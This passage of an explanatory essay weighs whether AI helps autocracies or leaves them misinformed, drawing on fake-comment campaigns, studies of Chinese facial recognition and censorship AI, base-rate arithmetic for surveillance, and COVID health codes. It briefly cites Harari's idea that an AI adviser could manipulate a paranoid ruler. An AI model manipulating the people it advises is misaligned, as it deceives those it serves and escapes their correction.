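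That headline is stronger than the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. The agency had contacted 172 people, and only five answered, too few to judge the rest. Its staff did find several messages sent from a single address under different names, and an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it, but a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the campaign's organizer says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

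Officials elsewhere have received similar messages. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as the senders of comments against air quality rules said they had sent nothing. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. As in Southern California, the firms involved advertise AI tools, but nobody has established that AI wrote the messages. The forgers in the net neutrality case did not use language models, and the forgers in these cases may not have either.

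Broader data show little sign that AI-generated comments are flooding agencies. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Those proceedings mainly attracted companies and trade groups, though, and a fake grassroots campaign would probably target a more popular subject. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, also contradicts the idea that low-quality comments swamp the process. Commenters bring specialized knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11 to 26 percent of cases.

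AI can distort a consultation even when nobody cheats. *DOCKET* asked language models how various rules should change and compared their answers with real comments. The models mostly repeated the arguments of government and industry, and rarely those of labor unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to take on a persona didn't help. A citizen who relies on a model for arguments may therefore submit those of government or industry instead of their own.

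Officials also lose one sign of how much people care. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that even if an agency verifies every commenter's identity, a long and well-argued letter no longer shows that its sender made an effort. For instance, a British service called Objector writes objections to planning applications in minutes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a couple designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a single application. The service helps people who have real objections, but a council can no longer tell from a letter whether its sender would have put in that much time.

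California's response shows how democracies can correct mistakes, and the limits of that correction. Reporters obtained the agency's records, and legislators cited the case when they debated a bill that the governor signed in September 2026, 15 months after the vote. Under the law, as described in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" entitled to take part in public consultations. It prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, but people may still use AI to write their own comments at a reasonable volume.

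That prohibition applies only to fakes made with AI, so it would not cover the case that prompted the law if CiviClick's denial is true. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the law, arguing that it raised barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Stricter identity checks could also discourage honest people from commenting. The agency sent the gas rules back to a committee and, by the time of Takemura's report, had set no date for reconsidering them.

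### What should democracies do about deluded autocrats?

Farrell and colleagues argue that China's rivals should not stand by if AI leaves its rulers worse informed, partly because the people living under such governments would suffer most. They mention the Great Leap famine and fear that Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, could become much worse. Foreigners could also suffer if AI amplifies nationalist prejudice and strengthens officials who want to seize territory.

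A more aggressive option would be to worsen the Chinese government's delusion by corrupting its administrative data or planting falsehoods on Chinese social media. The essay warns that these falsehoods could spread back to democracies, and that a badly misled government could make decisions nobody abroad can predict. It also rejects a race for AI dominance, which would deepen the rivalry without fixing either side's feedback problems.

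Instead, Farrell and colleagues propose shared international rules. They noted in 2022 that several Chinese agencies had published competing principles for AI. Some would leave the government unrestricted, while others at least implicitly recognized that AI could endanger the government too. Broad international principles might spread knowledge of these political risks. The essay does not say what the rules would contain or who would enforce them.

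In September 2026, Washington and Beijing took a small step in this direction. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese announcement says "AI." The two governments also agreed to hold their next exchange by November 2026.

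Like the essay's proposal, this plan has two rivals treating AI as a shared risk. But it provides for a dialogue and an incident channel rather than common rules, and the risks on the agenda are different. Before the September meeting, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) listed powerful new models and the tensions of the AI race as expected topics, and Asia Times (2026) added intellectual property. The published terms don't mention censorship, false official data or fake public opinion.

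There is a serious case against any cooperation. If machine learning weakens autocracies, teaching Beijing to avoid the technology's pitfalls gives away an advantage and could help it persecute the Uyghurs more effectively. Farrell and colleagues would reply that a deluded government is more dangerous to everyone than a well-informed one, and that both racing and sabotage risk catastrophe and possibly war.

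That is a better reason not to feed China false data than to expect much from shared rules. According to the essay, autocrats are misinformed because citizens are afraid and officials lie to get ahead, and no international principle would change the fear or the lying. Mistrust is another obstacle. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. After an earlier summit in May, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the strategic competition was unchanged and that further meetings would only manage tensions. An incident channel could still be useful, because two governments can warn each other about an accident without trusting each other's motives.

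## Does the evidence favor Wallace or the view that AI favors tyranny?

The advice in "Spirals of Delusion" makes sense only if machine learning leaves autocrats worse informed. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian whose claims provoked the essay, expected nearly the opposite, and later research offers some support for both views. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether AI helps a regime suppress people with whether it helps the regime understand them. Police can get better at preventing protests without the regime's leaders learning why people wanted to protest.

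### Harari's argument and his second thoughts

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two data-processing systems. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody could process that much concentrated information fast enough to decide well, and Harari thinks this is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it works better with more data. A government that ignores privacy and gathers everything about a billion people will therefore build better algorithms than one with partial data on a million. Harari concludes that the old handicap of authoritarian regimes "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century."

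The argument that AI favors tyranny is strongest for data that people have little chance or reason to falsify. For example, a state could require everyone to submit to DNA sequencing and hand over their health records, which would put its researchers far ahead in genetics and medicine. Wallace's work on GDP has little bearing on genomes, but it matters much more for officials' reports and citizens' public statements, because collecting more cautious answers may not make the data any more accurate.

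Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, applies a version of the argument to local officials. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, and Beijing is connecting the systems of different cities and provinces. The party can already monitor more than 20 percent of the population through a single pair of screens. Weber expects local officials to lose their ability to play down riots or exaggerate successes, because camera footage doesn't come from people seeking promotion. If he is right, AI will solve part of the problem that Wallace studied.

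Harari has become less certain that AI favors dictatorships. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from before the American election of November 2024, he called the idea only "one prominent hypothesis." He said that a centralized "Leninist AI" would sooner or later make a terrible mistake, and that nothing in a dictatorship would correct it. This is close to what Farrell, Newman and Wallace had argued two years earlier. He also thinks dictators should fear losing their own power to AI. Powerful subordinates overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, and he thinks an AI adviser could manipulate a paranoid ruler more easily than any general or courtier could.

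Farrell likewise admitted that nobody should have staked their life on his own side's "plausibility claims." He calls Harari "usefully wrong" and regularly assigns Harari's 2018 essay to his students.

### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

The best evidence that AI strengthens autocracy comes from economists. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. When unrest rose in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), its police bought more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

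This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases work. If police buy the most technology where people protest the most, a simple comparison could suggest that facial recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but doesn't depend on what the police own. Weather alone predicts unrest poorly, because on most days nobody is planning any. So they combined 18 weather measures with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, and had an algorithm choose the best predictors, such as thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

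They then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 (W_{it} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $U_{it}$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, $W_{it}$ is how favorable the weather was to unrest, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is how much facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the figures vary. The estimate for $\beta_2$ is about 0.92 and for $\beta_3$ about −0.23. When the weather is one standard deviation more favorable to unrest, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture one standard deviation above average. The reduction was half or more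 where police had bought facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras without the software had no such effect.

Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not weaken the effect of the weather, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or modern local governments. Past unrest didn't explain the result either.

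Some doubts remain because the weather is effectively random but the police's earlier purchases are not, and because the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level in two of the four models. "Unrest" is also a broad category. Only about a quarter of the recorded events are protests, and the rest are demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Still, the results are similar for all three types, and the effect is large enough to take seriously.

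Selling to the police also seems to help the companies. Within two years of a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. This supports Harari's suspicion that AI could remove an economic weakness of dictatorships, although Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs.

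They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI "yet." Their unrest data also end in 2020, two years before the largest antigovernment protests in China since 1989. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the anti-lockdown movement of 2022 grew for months despite extensive surveillance and online censorship.

All of this concerns suppression. Beraja and colleagues didn't measure what Beijing knows, and their result could even mean that it understands less. They cite earlier research suggesting that media reports of local unrest help the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition deters people from protesting, there is less unrest to report, and a grievance can grow without Beijing noticing.

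### What can a censor learn from silence?

Eddie Yang, now at Purdue University, tested how well AI can learn to censor people who already censor themselves. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored them with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who have learned not to write a dangerous phrase leave no examples of it for the AI to learn from. When a crisis makes them bolder, they use language that was rare or absent in the training data, just when the government most needs the AI to work. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because the new posts had the same gaps.

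This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of the idea that fear corrupts an autocrat's algorithms. The findings have not changed since Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quoted an earlier abstract. But neither abstract gives the size of the drop in accuracy, which matters because a censor that went from catching 95 percent of sensitive posts to 93 percent would still be very useful to the government.

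Yang also supplied the AI with posts from Chinese speakers on Twitter, where speech was more candid and the Chinese government could not delete it. The AI's accuracy improved considerably. This supports Wallace and his coauthors, because it suggests that the AI's errors came from what people on Weibo were leaving unsaid.

It also gives autocrats a partial solution, because a government can keep its own citizens quiet and still teach its censors what dissent looks like by using the words of people who are free to speak. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe this as half of a two-way exchange in which data from democracies improve repressive AI, while censorship and propaganda from autocracies end up in the data that train democracies' models. According to the summary on Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, they argue that autocracies have the advantage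 in this contest.

*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang 2024) gives an example of the second effect. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. A developer anywhere who wants encyclopedia articles in Chinese will find far more that suit the Chinese government. When someone asked ChatGPT why Mao was a great leader, it praised him more in Chinese than in English.

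Foreign data are only a partial remedy. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so there is relatively little uncensored Chinese text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people on Weibo and the messaging app WeChat use coded language that may look nothing like posts on Twitter. But censors who start with a general-purpose model probably face a milder shortage of data than those who train only on Weibo.

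Even a perfect supply of foreign posts would help mainly with censorship. Software could learn from the posts to recognize a complaint about local corruption, but they couldn't show how many people in Henan share the complaint or how angry they are. People who post on Twitter are a poor sample of those who stay silent on Weibo. Yang's workaround therefore helps a regime suppress people better but leaves most of the authoritarian information problem unsolved.

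### Ten real threats among a million people

Harari's 2018 essay describes a case in which surveillance software misread a simple message. In 2017 a Palestinian laborer posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software read the words as "Hurt them," and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they realized the mistake.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that errors like this are unavoidable when a government tries to predict who is dangerous. Someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. A low threshold leads the police to detain many innocent people, who may come to resent the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma."

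They imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom only ten are real threats. Suppose it is 99 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

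where $p$ is the share of real threats in the population, $s$ is the share of threats the system catches and $f$ is the share of innocent people it flags. With these numbers the answer is about 0.1 percent, so the police would have to investigate roughly a thousand people to find one real opponent.

A better system could have a lower $f$, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

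| Innocent people flagged | False alarms | Threats caught | Flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Because threats are so rare, the system must be extremely accurate before an alarm is good evidence of a threat, but nothing in the formula rules out that accuracy. The police can also check people twice. A second check that was 99 percent accurate and made mistakes unrelated to the first check's would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply, correctly, that human reviewers create a bottleneck, but software could do some of the reviewing. A harder problem is that two checks based on the same police records will tend to make the same mistakes.

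Their other reasons for doubting that better AI will help are more convincing. Once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they change their behavior, and the system's training data go out of date. Officials also adjust what they report, hiding incidents when Beijing wants stability and inflating threats when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how reliable they are. One can add that engineers can't measure false alarms without knowing who really was a threat. If the police detain someone in advance, nobody finds out whether that person would have done anything.

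False alarms don't always hurt a ruler much, either. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from democracies and autocracies, including a platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They found that such systems enable repression partly by recording traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. If the police mostly suspect a minority with little power to resist, thousands of wrongful detentions may do terrible harm without threatening the government.

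China's health codes are the main case in "The Limits of Authoritarian AI." During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. The system sent some people into quarantine by mistake and gave them no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan tried to protest a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from traveling.

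The mistaken quarantines fit the calibration dilemma well, but the codes measured the risk of infection rather than dissent. In the Henan case, by contrast, officials knew that the depositors were not sick. They corrupted a tool that Beijing needed for tracking the virus in order to contain a local embarrassment, much as earlier officials had corrupted GDP figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian also link the codes to the protests of November 2022 and to Beijing's sudden retreat from zero-COVID. The codes probably added to the anger, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the lockdowns.

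Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for some kinds of repression, such as identifying known people, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human investigators. Their view is consistent with "AI-tocracy," since recognizing a face in a protest is much easier than predicting which of a million strangers will organize the next one.

### Seeing a crowd and understanding it

The cameras Weber writes about are the most direct challenge to Wallace's argument, because they could show Beijing a riot that a local official would like to hide. Wallace has said that satellites and image recognition make some lies harder to tell. But Weber mostly describes what the technology can do and what the party hopes to gain from it, and he doesn't test whether Beijing's decisions have improved. Information from distant places such as Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

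His own examples show that a picture may explain little. In 2022, thousands of people in Shanghai protested after ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, more than 3,000 kilometers away. Cameras could record the crowd once it had gathered, but they couldn't show beforehand that people in Shanghai would feel so strongly about those deaths. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometers at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities could monitor the rides for weeks with AI, drones and cameras, but events still shocked them. Weber counts this among their failures to prevent large crowds.

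Better information also poses a political risk for Beijing. Chinese security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because the complaints direct anger away from the central leadership. Weber notes that once citizens believe central leaders can see everything, they may ask why those leaders have done nothing. This gives the leaders a reason not to look too closely, which fits Wallace's disputed claim that Beijing once chose limited vision.

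A regime may also survive without understanding its people. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people. A reader of Farrell's 2023 post, writing as LFC, argued that China's Communist Party has been able to rule since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion because its elite is loyal, it is closely tied to the army, and civil society is weak. If so, AI could badly mislead the Party without bringing it down, though ordinary people would still suffer from the Party's mistakes.

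AI might eventually make it easier to rule people without understanding them. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, quotes the argument that autocrats now depend on people to carry out their orders, and that most people, unlike machines, have limits to how cruel they are willing to be. Weber expects Chinese police robots to start arresting dissidents, but when he wrote in 2025, they were only allowed to identify suspicious behavior. The surveillance system still relied on police officers and millions of informers, who have their own reasons to tell their superiors what they want to hear.
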